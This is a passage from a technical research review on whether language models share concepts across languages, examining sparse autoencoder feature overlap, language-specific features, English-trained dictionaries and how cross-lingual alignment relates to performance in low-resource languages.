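The selection explains some of the gap between Serbian and the other two languages, since every feature had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. It cannot explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts, because neither was used in the selection, and translation errors cannot explain it either, because the words are identical. The most likely cause is that the model has seen less Serbian in Cyrillic. Karne cites estimates that Serbian makes up 0.2 to 0.27% of web pages and that about 30% of Serbian text is in Cyrillic. By these estimates, Serbian Cyrillic would make up 0.06 to 0.08% of the web, below the 0.1% threshold that Yoo and colleagues use for low-resource languages.

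At layer 53, the features still fired on about two thirds of the Cyrillic sentences. Serbian is closely related to Russian, which has plenty of Cyrillic text, so the model may do considerably worse on an isolated language with equally little text.

Sharing also depends on the kind of concept. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) lists the 100 features most strongly associated with slang for each of three languages: English, Hebrew and Russian. Only nine or ten features, depending on the layer, were on all three lists, and about 210 were on just one. This overlap is still more than chance, since random lists had an average of 0.74 features in common. Informal language may differ more between cultures than plural number does.

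### Features that belong to one language

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE-LAPE, a method for finding features that are active mainly in one language rather than shared. It identifies them by the entropy of their firing rates across languages. The researchers applied it to Llama 3.2 1B in 15 languages, with a dictionary of 131,072 features for each of the 16 layers. They decomposed the updates from each layer's feed-forward network, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues decomposed the whole hidden state.

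Andrylie and colleagues considered features that were active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. They called a feature language-specific if it was active less than half as often in every other language. They found 540 such features, mostly in the middle to late layers. Another 503 features met these thresholds but were shared by several languages. Those shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers.

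The method mostly finds features for things that occur throughout a text, such as function words, word endings and sentence structure. A feature for water would fire on far fewer than 10% of tokens, so neither count would include it. The counts therefore don't measure what share of the model's concepts is language-specific.

Andrylie and colleagues tested the features' effect on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Suppressing the features of one language raised perplexity mainly in that language. Activating them had little effect on that language but could raise perplexity sharply in the others. Suppressing the features common to all 15 languages raised perplexity in every language. At the strongest setting, it rose by 10% in English and French and by 26% in Turkish and Bulgarian. The model may depend more on shared features in Turkish and Bulgarian, or the intervention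 may have been stronger relative to the features' normal activity in those languages.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan et al., 2025) reports a similar result in ten languages, using just two features per language. Removing one language's features from the hidden states harmed predictions in that language much more than in the others. Context also affected how strongly the features activated. A French noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly, and the French one less strongly, when it came at the end of a Spanish sentence.

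Language-specific features are compatible with a shared concept space. Like the language offset, they indicate which language the model is processing, while other features can carry the meaning. The two studies show how models distinguish well-known languages, but none of the languages studied is low-resource by the usual measures, so it remains unclear whether models fail to connect lesser-known languages with others.

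Some studies also compare only the language-specific features, which makes languages look more separate than they are. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted text in languages such as Hindi into Latin letters and looked for language-specific features in both versions. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the set for the Latin version had almost nothing in common with English. By contrast, Karne found an overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts, but counted every active feature, including those for content. Serbian readers also regularly use both scripts, whereas Verma and colleagues used a program to produce the Latin versions. Their result suggests that many "Hindi features" are features of Devanagari text, but it doesn't show that the model represents the meaning of the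 two versions separately.

### Weaker activation in Malayalam and Hindi

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly features activate, which measures of overlap don't capture. They machine-translated short English phrases that strongly activated particular features of Gemma 2 2B into nine other languages. They then compared the average activation in Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian with that in five languages they class as medium- to low-resource: Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam.

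Activation was lower in the second group throughout the model. The gap peaked at 26.3% at layer 6 and was still 19.9% at layer 25, the last layer. Yet the cosine similarity with English stayed above 0.7 in most layers for every language. Sin and colleagues conclude that high similarity can hide differences in how strongly the model represents the content. Without a comparison with unrelated phrases, however, the high cosines may be weak evidence of shared content.

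Translation quality may also contribute to the activation gap. The phrases extended only three tokens to either side of the word that activated the feature most. Such fragments are hard to translate, and the translation models are probably worse at Malayalam than at Spanish. Choosing phrases that activate the feature strongly in English also guarantees that most translations will score lower than the originals, but this affects both groups of languages, so it is less likely to explain the gap between them.

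Averaging also hides whether a concept is weak on every phrase or missing from some. A feature that fires at full strength on 80% of the Malayalam phrases and not at all on the rest has the same average as one that fires at 80% strength on all of them. The first pattern means that the model, the translation or the dictionary fails on one phrase in five, whereas the second means that the concept is always present but fainter.

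Sin and colleagues then trained the model further to bring its activations in other languages closer to those in English. At layer 20, activation rose by 94% in Marathi, 88% in Malayalam and 86% in Hindi. It also rose by about 70% in Russian and 67% in Chinese, so the gains were not limited to languages with less data. English kept at least 90% of its original activation.

Test performance changed much less than activation. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, the original model scored 53.7% in English and 26.3% in Malayalam, and guessing would score about 25%. The training raised the Malayalam score by 1.4 points. Because the training directly rewarded higher activation, the large increase in activation is not evidence that the model understood more Malayalam. The small gain on the test might also have come from seeing more Malayalam text rather than from the higher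 activation. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) discusses the related idea of transferring features from high-resource languages.

### Overlap grows with the length of a text

In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) noticed that the feature overlap between English texts and their French translations rises with the length of the text. They considered two explanations. Longer texts might accumulate features unrelated to meaning, such as weak accidental activations or features for the position in a text. Alternatively, the model might interpret a text better as it processes more of it, and so represent more of the meaning that the two versions share.

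Jermyn and Gurnee compared individual sentences in translated paragraphs to decide between these explanations. First and last sentences are about equally long on average, so accidental activations should affect them equally, but the last sentences usually had the higher overlap. They then paired English sentences with unrelated French ones. Unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first sentences, whereas they should have overlapped more if position features caused the increase. Both results suggest that the model's representation becomes richer and more specific to the content as the text goes on.

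Most tests use isolated sentences, and Sin and colleagues used fragments of about seven tokens. Such short inputs may understate how much even English and French share. They could understate the overlap more for Swahili if the model needs more context to identify unfamiliar words, but Jermyn and Gurnee tested only English and French. Repeating their comparison with Swahili paragraphs would test this. If the Swahili–English overlap came closer to the French–English overlap by the last sentence, the model would have the shared concepts but need more context to use them. If the gap stayed constant, that would suggest some concepts are missing and more context cannot supply them.

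The texts should match in content rather than in number of tokens, since a tokenizer may split a Swahili paragraph into twice as many tokens as its English equivalent. Cutting both after 100 tokens would give the model less of the story in Swahili.

### When one concept activates different features

A dictionary can also assign different features to a concept that the model represents in the same way. One cause is feature splitting, in which a dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller dictionary would have one broad feature. Another is absorption. Every cat is an animal, so a complete description of a hidden state about a cat would include both the "cat" and "animal" features. The dictionary can use one fewer active feature by adding the animal direction to its "cat" feature. The "animal" feature then fires for dogs and horses but not for cats. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves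 that, in a simple model of this situation, absorption makes the description sparser without increasing the reconstruction error, so training for sparsity encourages absorption.

A dictionary trained on a lot of French text about water could likewise combine the French and water directions into a single feature for "water in French". English and French sentences about water would then activate different features, even if their hidden states contained the same water direction.

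In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise toxic text from the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. The overlap between languages was only about 0.06 to 0.26 for the 20 most important features in each language. Yet classifiers trained on English still worked in the other languages, with a moderate loss of accuracy. These classifiers used the full set of features, so many less important ones may have carried the shared information.

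Features that combine a concept with a language are unlikely to be the main reason Wolof or Malayalam has low overlap with English. A dictionary learns a separate feature for a combination only if that combination appears often enough in its training data, which usually contains very little text in these languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained only on English represent features specific to other languages weakly or not at all. Splitting concepts into language-specific features should therefore lower the overlap with English more for French than for Wolof.

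Splitting within English is a more serious problem for low-resource text. An English sentence might activate a narrow feature for Olympic athletes, while its Serbian translation activates only a broader one for sport. The overlap score does not count the broader feature as even a partial match. Karne points out that this could explain some of the missed features, since the model may be less confident about the content rather than have lost it completely.

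Faint activation probably has the largest effect, because an SAE sets scores below a threshold to zero, so a weakened feature can disappear entirely. If every score in a low-resource language were 26% lower than in English, about the largest gap that Sin and colleagues found, a threshold of 1 would keep a feature whose score fell from 3 to 2.2 but remove one whose score fell from 1.2 to 0.9. Harrasse and colleagues also trace their models' failures in languages other than English partly to weakly active features in the late layers.

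Low-resource text can also produce more activity. In Llama 3, Xu and colleagues found that neurons fired most often for low-resource languages of the Uralic family, and they suggest that these languages are harder for the model to process. Their result concerns neurons rather than SAE features, but extra active features would also lower the overlap. If an English sentence activated 15 features and its translation activated all 15 of them plus 15 others, the overlap would be only 0.5.

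The encoder's scores before the threshold is applied could separate these cases, which overlap alone cannot do. If a Swahili sentence about water scored just below the threshold for the water feature, and unrelated Swahili sentences scored far lower, the hidden state would represent the concept weakly. If the water sentence scored as low as the unrelated ones, the hidden state would contain no sign of water in the direction that English uses.

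## Whether dictionaries trained mostly on English exaggerate the gap

If researchers train an SAE almost entirely on English text, low feature overlap between Wolof and English could come from the dictionary rather than the model. An English-heavy dictionary can also hide differences between the two languages, so it can either exaggerate or understate the gap.

### The text behind the public dictionaries

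Many researchers use public dictionaries instead of training their own. *Gemma Scope* (2024) introduced Google's collection for Gemma 2, and *Llama Scope* (2024) introduced one for Llama 3.1 8B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the training text of both with that of two newer collections, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. Andrylie and colleagues used and described dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI published for Llama 3.2 1B.

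| Dictionaries | Models | Training text | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | a sample of the first Gemma's training data | mainly English, exact mix unpublished |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | proprietary | unpublished |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a public corpus | mostly English |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Qwen3's training data | exact mix unpublished |
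| EleutherAI's | Llama 3.2 1B | a sample of RedPajama-v2 | mainly English, German, French, Spanish and Italian |

Qwen-Scope probably has the most varied training text. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. But developers train a dictionary on only a small sample of such a collection. If a language makes up 0.01% of the text, a sample of a billion tokens contains 100,000 tokens of it, about as much as a short novel. Training a dictionary on the model's own mix of languages may therefore involve almost no text in the rarest ones.

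*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a second set of dictionaries for Qwen3, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of English web pages. Comparing the two sets would not isolate the effect of language, because Qwen-Scope's Qwen3 dictionaries are for the base models and the newer ones are for instruction-tuned versions.

### How a dictionary can exaggerate the gap

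An SAE's threshold can make a weakly represented concept look absent. If a feature for water has a threshold of 1.0 and scores 1.3 on an English sentence but 0.9 on the Swahili translation, it does not fire in Swahili, even though its score is 69% of the English one.

The Swahili score can even be lower when the concept is just as strong. Before the threshold applies, the encoder's score for a feature is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state:

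$$s = w \cdot h + c$$

Here $w$ is the pattern the feature detects and $c$ is a constant. The hidden state $h$ includes the language offset $z_\ell$, so the score includes $w \cdot z_\ell$. If that term is 0 for English and −0.4 for Swahili, the same amount of "water" gives a score of 1.3 in English and 0.9 in Swahili. Training on English alone doesn't prevent this, because the Swahili offset never appears in the training data. If the training text included enough Swahili, failing to detect "water" there would increase the reconstruction error, and training would adjust $w$ or the threshold.

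An experimenter could test whether the offset between the two languages hides features by adding the English mean minus the Swahili mean to every Swahili hidden state before running the encoder. Any features that then reappeared on the right sentences would have been missing only because of the offset. The offset can also raise a feature's score, so a water feature might fire on Swahili text that has nothing to do with water.

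Sin and colleagues found weaker feature activation in Malayalam and other languages with less data, and considered whether their dictionary was the cause. They think the model is more likely the cause. They found that the languages were well aligned in the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors, and that the gap appeared at the layer they analysed with the SAE. The model also scored lower on tests in these languages. Neither observation rules out the dictionary, because they used it only at the layer where the gap appeared, and a model can be worse at Malayalam while the dictionary exaggerates the difference.

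Narrow English features can also exaggerate the gap, because a translation may not activate them. In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found one English feature for conversation and storytelling and another for formal or factual writing. They suspect that English features are more specialised because English dominates the training text of both the model and the dictionary.

### How a dictionary can hide part of the gap

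If a dictionary is trained on English text and no Swahili, every feature that fires on a Swahili sentence was learned from English, and anything those features can't represent becomes reconstruction error. The dictionary may therefore have no Swahili-only features by the evenness measure, which compares how often a feature fires in each language, no matter how differently the model handles Swahili.

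The overlap between translations can rise for the same reason. Suppose an English sentence has ten active components in the model. Its Swahili translation also has ten, of which five are shared with the English sentence and five never occur in English text. With a complete dictionary, five of the 15 features would be shared, an overlap of 0.33. An English-only dictionary would miss the five components that never occur in English, so five of ten features would be shared and the overlap would rise to 0.5.

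The outcome depends on how the SAE selects features. The example assumes a threshold, which lets the number of active features fall. An SAE that keeps the ten highest scores usually has ten active features on every text, so it would fill the five empty places with English features that fit the Swahili sentence poorly. If none of these were active on the English version, the overlap would return to 0.33, but only because of the poorly fitting features. Two English-trained dictionaries could therefore have different biases on the same hidden states.

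### Features for languages outside the training text

Real dictionaries contain features that respond mainly to languages barely included in their training text. Andrylie and colleagues found features specific to Thai, Hindi and Korean in EleutherAI's dictionaries, which were trained mainly on text in five European languages. The text that most strongly activated one Thai feature contained the word "Thailand", and two Korean features responded most to text about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet.

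Some of these features may come from stray passages of Thai or Korean in the corpus. Others may represent something else and happen to activate on a new language. One "Turkish" feature also responds to verb endings common in Romance languages. The SAE could have learned it from Spanish, French or Italian, which are among the main training languages, with Turkish endings activating it later. A "Japanese" feature responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words, which suggests it represents something other than Japanese.

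Gemma Scope 2 also has features that respond to lower-resource languages. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) ran 500 groups of translated FLORES-200 sentences through Gemma 3 12B. For each language, they looked for the features whose average activation differed most from their average in the other languages. They found features that were much more active in Swahili, Tamil and Estonian, and the differences were far larger than for a randomly chosen feature.

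They then used the three features with the largest differences to steer the model as it chose between two answers, A and B, to questions about causes and effects. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 61.0% in Swahili and from 56.0% to 66.0% in Tamil, but only from 54.3% to 55.8% in Estonian. These gains are weak evidence that the features carry useful information about the languages, because Wang and Koehn added the same vector for every question in a language, after the last layer and just before the model chose a letter. This moves every decision towards the same letter by the same amount, so it can help only by correcting a general preference for A or B. The low starting accuracy in high-resource languages (59.0% in Chinese, compared with about 50% for guessing) also suggests such a preference.

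An English-trained dictionary may have a few features that detect Swahili text but lack the ones needed to describe what a Swahili sentence means, so it is too simple to say that it has no Swahili features.

### Reconstruction error by language

Reconstruction error should indicate where a dictionary fails, but few studies report it by language. Qian and Scherrer measured it for the last token of their multilingual translation prompts. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the error's length to the hidden state's length. Gemma Scope 2 scored 90 to 96%, Qwen-Scope 45 to 73%, and Llama Scope 26 to 55%. These dictionary collections differ in design and describe different models, so the training languages may explain little of the ranking. Still, any analysis of Llama Scope's features on these prompts leaves out a large part of the hidden state.

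Crowding can also make a high score misleading. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in some layers of Qwen3. At that level, a dictionary that reproduced only the vector common to all hidden states would score about 90%, despite losing everything that distinguishes one text from another. Researchers should therefore subtract the mean hidden state before computing the error.

Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the model's predictions instead. The lower scores they report for Turkish and Chinese are consistent with a dictionary bias, but could also arise because some languages are harder to reconstruct.

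A higher error in Swahili would not be enough to show that a dictionary lacked Swahili training text, because error may differ between languages even when the training data is balanced. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes small SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 2,000 spatial reasoning problems per language. On one task, the SAE left 0.04% of the variation unexplained in English and 0.35% in Chinese, nearly nine times as much. Both values are tiny, however, and this was the widest gap in absolute error that the study reports.

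### English-only and multilingual dictionaries compared

A fair comparison needs dictionaries that differ only in the language of their training text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* comes closest to this. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it compares SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Tibetan, Maltese and Afrikaans. Both sets used the same design and training settings.

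Each set drew on a selection of 2.1 billion tokens, but each SAE trained on only about 123 million of them (30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens), or roughly six million per language in the multilingual set.

The experiment tested how well the SAEs could control the language of a translation. The model received an English sentence with an instruction in one language, such as German, to translate it. The experimenters tried to steer the output into a different language, such as Arabic. They took each feature's average activation on Arabic text, subtracted its average for the other languages, and added the difference to the active features. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language and their score on COMET, an automatic estimate of translation quality.

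| Model and layer | Intended language, 21-language SAE | Intended language, English-only SAE | COMET, 21-language SAE | COMET, English-only SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.4% | 52.2% | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24.3% | 21.7% | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 6 | 54.2% | 68.8% | 39.8 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 66.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 57.0% | 60.9% | 73.3 | 71.6 |
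| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 24.1% | 21.3% | 68.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 11.3 | 31.9 |

The figures in *Multilingual Steering by Design* support a weaker claim than its conclusion that multilingual SAEs consistently work better. In Gemma, the multilingual SAEs had a small advantage at the layers where steering worked best. In Llama, steering with the English-only SAEs produced the intended language more often up to layer 15, but the translations were worse. The choice of layer mattered far more than the training languages did. In a smaller test on summaries, the English-only SAE at layer 15 of Llama produced the intended language 44.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the multilingual one.

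It is surprising that the English-only SAEs worked at all. Each language seems to activate the English features in its own proportions, so average activations can identify a language even if no single feature represents it.

These results do not show how well either kind of dictionary describes the meaning of low-resource text. The sentence to translate was always in English, so the model never had to extract its content from Tibetan or Maltese. The experimenters also added the reconstruction error back to the hidden state after each intervention. This is sensible for steering, but it means dictionaries were not penalized for what they failed to describe. The main scores are averages over all the languages, which can hide poor results in the three with the least text.

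The same study tested the public Llama Scope dictionaries, and steering with them almost never worked. The intended language appeared in 2.4% of outputs at layer 6 and in less than 0.5% at the other four layers tested. *Multilingual Steering by Design* attributes this to the dictionaries' design and English-heavy training text. The English-heavy text cannot be the main reason, since dictionaries trained only on English Wikipedia did far better on the same model. The study also used one steering strength for all the Llama dictionaries, which may not have suited Llama Scope.

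This comparison also provides evidence that a dictionary can hide differences between languages. The researchers measured what they called separability. They subtracted the average vector for all other languages from each language's average, then calculated the share of variation among these differences that lay outside a single main direction. Separability was lower in Llama Scope's features than in the original hidden states at every layer.

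The main direction may not be structure that the languages share, which is the interpretation in *Multilingual Steering by Design* and is doubtful. Each vector is one language's difference from the others, so the vectors have to balance out and cannot all point the same way. Low separability means that the languages differ mostly along one axis, with some on each side. Llama Scope thus reduces the differences between languages to fewer dimensions than the model uses, so researchers who examined only its features would miss some of these differences.

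### Small models with balanced dictionaries

Harrasse and colleagues removed the dictionary's bias toward English by training each cross-layer transcoder on equal amounts of data from each language. They found shared features in the middle layers of their 12-layer models whether the models' training text was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English. These shared features therefore cannot result from a dictionary that has only English features.

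The pattern appeared in Meta's larger Llama 3.2 1B model but not in the four-layer models, where features were about equally multilingual in every layer.

The balanced dictionaries also revealed weaknesses in languages other than English. In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic version of a prompt for the opposite of "men" did not activate a group of features for men and women that most of the other languages activated. The Arabic prompt activated the group once the English share fell to 50%. Since the dictionary was trained on as much Arabic as English in each case, the difference must come largely from the model.

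"Lacked" may be too strong a word, because these analyses also apply a cutoff. Harrasse and colleagues kept only the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the answer, so a group of faint features could be present but excluded.

When the researchers artificially activated the missing group of features and weakened the features that copied "men" from the prompt, the model gave the correct Arabic answer. They tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked. This shows that the features can produce the right answer, but it is weaker evidence that their absence caused the wrong one, because a strong enough push towards "women" would probably succeed whatever the original problem was.

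Even with equal shares of training text, English activated the relevant features most strongly. Harrasse and colleagues trace part of this to the tokenizer, which used an average of 1.97 tokens per word for Arabic and 1.53 for English. They judged 89% of the Arabic tokens to be meaningless fragments, compared with 58% of the English ones. The Arabic word for "radar" was split into three pieces that cut across its parts. Words split into fragments were more weakly connected to the features the model needed for the answer.

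To find out what the models were missing, the researchers trained them further on Arabic, Chinese or German and updated the transcoders to match. The features changed most in the last layers, and those that changed a lot also became stronger. This is the main evidence that weak late features are to blame. Further training on English would have been a useful control, since the last layers might change most regardless of the language.

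They report that 77% of the features specific to another language were also specific to English when English made up 20% of the training text, and 84% when it made up 90%. But by their definition, at least half of the texts that activate a language-specific feature must be in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those texts were in each, which should almost never happen. They must have calculated the percentages some other way, which makes them hard to interpret and poor evidence that English-heavy training pulls other languages towards English.

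The larger limitation is that none of the five languages was truly scarce. The 12-layer models learned from 3.55 billion tokens, so a language with a 2.5% share contributed about 89 million. At 0.1%, the upper limit that Yoo and colleagues use for low-resource languages, it would have contributed 3.6 million. The models are also very small by current standards, with at most 178 million parameters. The study is good evidence that weak features can be real rather than an artefact of an English dictionary, but the researchers did not train an English dictionary on the same models, so the study cannot show how much one would have exaggerated the weakness.

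### The missing test

No study appears to have measured feature overlap in a low-resource language with dictionaries that differ only in language mix. Such a test would use one model and at least two SAEs, one trained on English alone and one on equal amounts of many languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Wolof. The SAEs would need to match in size, amount of training text and average number of active features. For each language, the experimenter would report the reconstruction error and how much more the features overlap between English sentences and their translations than between shuffled pairs.

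The two measurements are most informative together. These are the main possible outcomes for Swahili when the balanced SAE replaces the English-only one:

| Reconstruction error | Overlap with English | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| falls | rises | the English-only SAE exaggerated the gap |
| falls | falls | the English-only SAE hid part of the gap |
| falls | stays low | the model represents Swahili differently or weakly, or the two biases cancel out |
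| stays high | any change | the balanced SAE also describes Swahili too poorly to decide |

Checking the encoder's scores before the threshold is applied would help explain the third outcome. If the Swahili scores stayed well below the English ones in both SAEs, the model would be the more likely cause.

The balanced SAE would also have fewer features for English. Those features would probably be broader and so match more easily, which could raise the overlap for every language. Measuring the overlap between English sentences and their English paraphrases with each SAE would reveal this effect. Training each SAE from several random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance.

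The test would take little compute. Each SAE in *Multilingual Steering by Design* took about three hours to train on a single graphics processor, and both the English-only and multilingual sets are public, so a first version would need no training. An experimenter could run the FLORES-200 sentences in Tibetan, Maltese and Afrikaans through both sets and compare the results. Maltese would probably be the most useful, because Afrikaans is very close to Dutch, one of the 21 training languages, and the models may handle Tibetan too poorly for either SAE to extract much.

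## Whether weak alignment causes poor performance

Languages with little training text tend to have both weak alignment with English and low accuracy. The weak alignment could cause the low accuracy. If a model's later layers learned arithmetic or facts mostly from English text, they may be unable to use hidden states that differ from the English ones. But the lack of training text could also cause both problems. A model trained on little Swahili learns few Swahili words, which would lower its alignment scores and its accuracy separately. Alignment may also be one obstacle among several, in which case improving it would help only where the model can do the rest of the task.

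### Alignment and accuracy across languages

The broadest comparison comes from Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*. They tested seven open-weight models, with about 4 to 122 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. Nine of the benchmarks test knowledge and understanding, and six test reasoning, such as school maths and common sense. For each model and language, they also computed CKA between the middle-layer hidden states of FLORES-200 sentences in that language and in English. They then fitted a statistical model that treats each test score as a sum:

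$$\text{score} = \text{benchmark} + \text{model} + \text{language} + \beta_1\,\text{CKA} + \beta_2\,\text{resource class} + \dots + \text{noise}$$

The terms left out here include tokenizer fertility, script, language family and distance from English. Each coefficient $\beta$ is the change in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in its predictor, with the others held fixed. The table gives three of these coefficients in percentage points of accuracy, with 90% intervals.

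| Predictor | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with English | +6.5 (5.1 to 7.9) | +9.4 (7.4 to 11.6) |
| Resource class | +2.2 (−0.5 to 5.0) | +3.7 (0.2 to 7.0) |
| Tokenizer fertility | −2.1 (−5.0 to 0.5) | −5.1 (−11.2 to 0.7) |

CKA was the only numerical predictor whose interval excluded zero for both kinds of test. Its coefficient was 5.3 points in a smaller analysis of translation and summarisation across 12 Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages.

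Uppadhyay and colleagues call these results correlational. Including resource class in the analysis does not control for the amount of training text, because Joshi and colleagues' classes do not measure that amount and are the same for every model. Two languages in the same class can make up very different shares of a model's training text.

A simple example shows how this could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose performance depends only on $D$, the amount of good training text the model saw in a language, and $D$ has a variance of 1. Alignment $A$ is $D$ plus random noise with a variance of 0.5, and resource class $R$ is $D$ plus noise with a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of performance is then

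$$\hat{D} = 0.5\,A + 0.25\,R$$

Neither alignment nor resource class affects performance here. Alignment has the larger coefficient only because it more accurately indicates how much text the model was trained on.

When Uppadhyay and colleagues left out CKA and fertility, the coefficient for resource class was higher, at 3.8 points for understanding and 5.7 for reasoning. Including them would lower the coefficient if more training text raised accuracy partly by improving alignment, or if CKA were just a better indicator of the amount of training text. With every predictor included, a given model still typically did about 5 points better or worse in a given language than the sum of the estimated effects. Uppadhyay and colleagues suspect that undisclosed choices about training data explain these differences, and the same choices could affect CKA.

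Al Ali and colleagues' comparison of 27 alignment scores raises the same problem. In each of six models, the best score had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.97 with reading accuracy across 44 languages. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of many for that model, and the best score was not always the same one.

Al Ali and colleagues also found that a language's alignment with English was closely related to its average alignment with all the other languages. In Qwen3 14B, the correlation was above 0.8 for most of the scores. A language that matches English poorly therefore tends to match other languages poorly too, which would make sense if the scores mostly reflect how well the model knows that language. In translation between two languages other than English, alignment with English predicted quality at least as well as the alignment between the two languages. They interpret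 this as evidence of an English pivot, but the model's general familiarity with each language could also explain it.

### Comparing languages and comparing models

*DEPART* and Holmström and colleagues made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Holmström and colleagues, who found that CKA hardly predicted transfer from English, compared models using a single CKA score for each, averaged over languages with plenty of text. *DEPART* gave each model its own baseline, so its coefficient mainly reflects whether the same model does better in languages with higher CKA. Its languages also differ much more in resources. CKA could therefore help predict which languages a model handles well without showing which of two models is better.

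Pooling results from several models can reverse a correlation that holds within each one. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) trained three models for African languages on a task in one language and tested them in another, with 816 runs across 12 languages and three tasks. One of their measures was the cosine similarity of true translations minus that of average sentence pairs. Within each model, this difference had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.60 with success at recognising names. When they pooled the three models, the correlation was −0.18, because the model with the largest average difference was also the least accurate.

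However, Idris and colleagues also found that CKA predicted transfer poorly within single models, with an average correlation of 0.10 over nine combinations of model and task, compared with 0.40 for retrieval. Whether a study compares languages or models therefore can't fully explain why CKA works in one study and not another. Idris and colleagues also used models that predict missing words rather than continue a text, and measured CKA in the final layer instead of the middle. The choice of layer is unlikely to be the whole reason, because *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) also used the last layer. There, CKA predicted how well models could use solved examples in one language to answer questions in another, and did so better than linguistic similarity.

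Another possible reason that retrieval scores predicted transfer better than CKA is that they depend on shared directions. CKA ignores rotations, so it can be high even if a classifier trained on Hausa relies on directions that the model does not use for Wolof.

The same reasoning applies to a model's own later layers. If weak alignment hurts a language because its concepts are not represented in the directions these layers use, then retrieval should predict accuracy better than CKA does. Uppadhyay and colleagues used only CKA, so their results do not show whether shared directions matter or whether languages the model handles well just have sentence representations arranged more like those of English.

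The link between alignment and performance can also be weak. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of languages in Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. The correlation between cosine similarity and cross-lingual performance averaged 0.16 over four tests and ranged from −0.14 to 0.53. They suggest the correlation may be weak because they used only a few training examples. They also used raw cosines, which depend heavily on how crowded the hidden states are.

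### Single questions within a language

Comparing questions within one language avoids much of this uncertainty, because the total amount of training text in that language is the same for every question. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using a measure called DALI, which requires multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a question consists of the sentence "I am a cat" and the continuations "Meow" and "Woof", with a French translation of each. The experimenter joins the sentence to each continuation in each language and compares the model's hidden states for the four combinations. The question counts as aligned if each English combination is closer to its French translation than to the other French combination.

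With only two options, a question can easily pass the basic test by chance. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore also used a stricter version, which requires translations to be closer to each other than different continuations in the same language are. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of Hindi story questions passed the basic test and 64.9% passed the stricter one. For a third measure, they applied Kargaran and colleagues' retrieval test to the passages without the answer options.

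Ravisankar and colleagues took the questions that Llama answered correctly in English and divided them by whether Llama also answered them correctly in the other language. They compared the share of aligned questions in the two groups for 11 combinations of language and benchmark, using all three measures. In 30 of the 33 comparisons, alignment was more common among the questions Llama answered correctly in both languages. The largest difference was 14.4 percentage points, for German reading questions.

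Only eight of the 33 differences were statistically significant, five of them in Hindi. If alignment and success were unrelated, one or two would be significant by chance. The comparisons also overlap, since the three measures use the same questions. The association is probably real but modest.

Even within a single language, a link between weak alignment and wrong answers could have another cause. Rare words may make a passage both hard to represent and hard to answer questions about, and a translation error would do the same. Words also differ in how often they appear in the training text, so comparing questions within a language does not completely remove the effect of the amount of training data.

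### Copying English states into failed runs

Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching to test for a causal effect. They took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. They copied the hidden state of one token near the end of the English prompt into the model's run on the same question in the other language, then checked whether the model chose the right letter.

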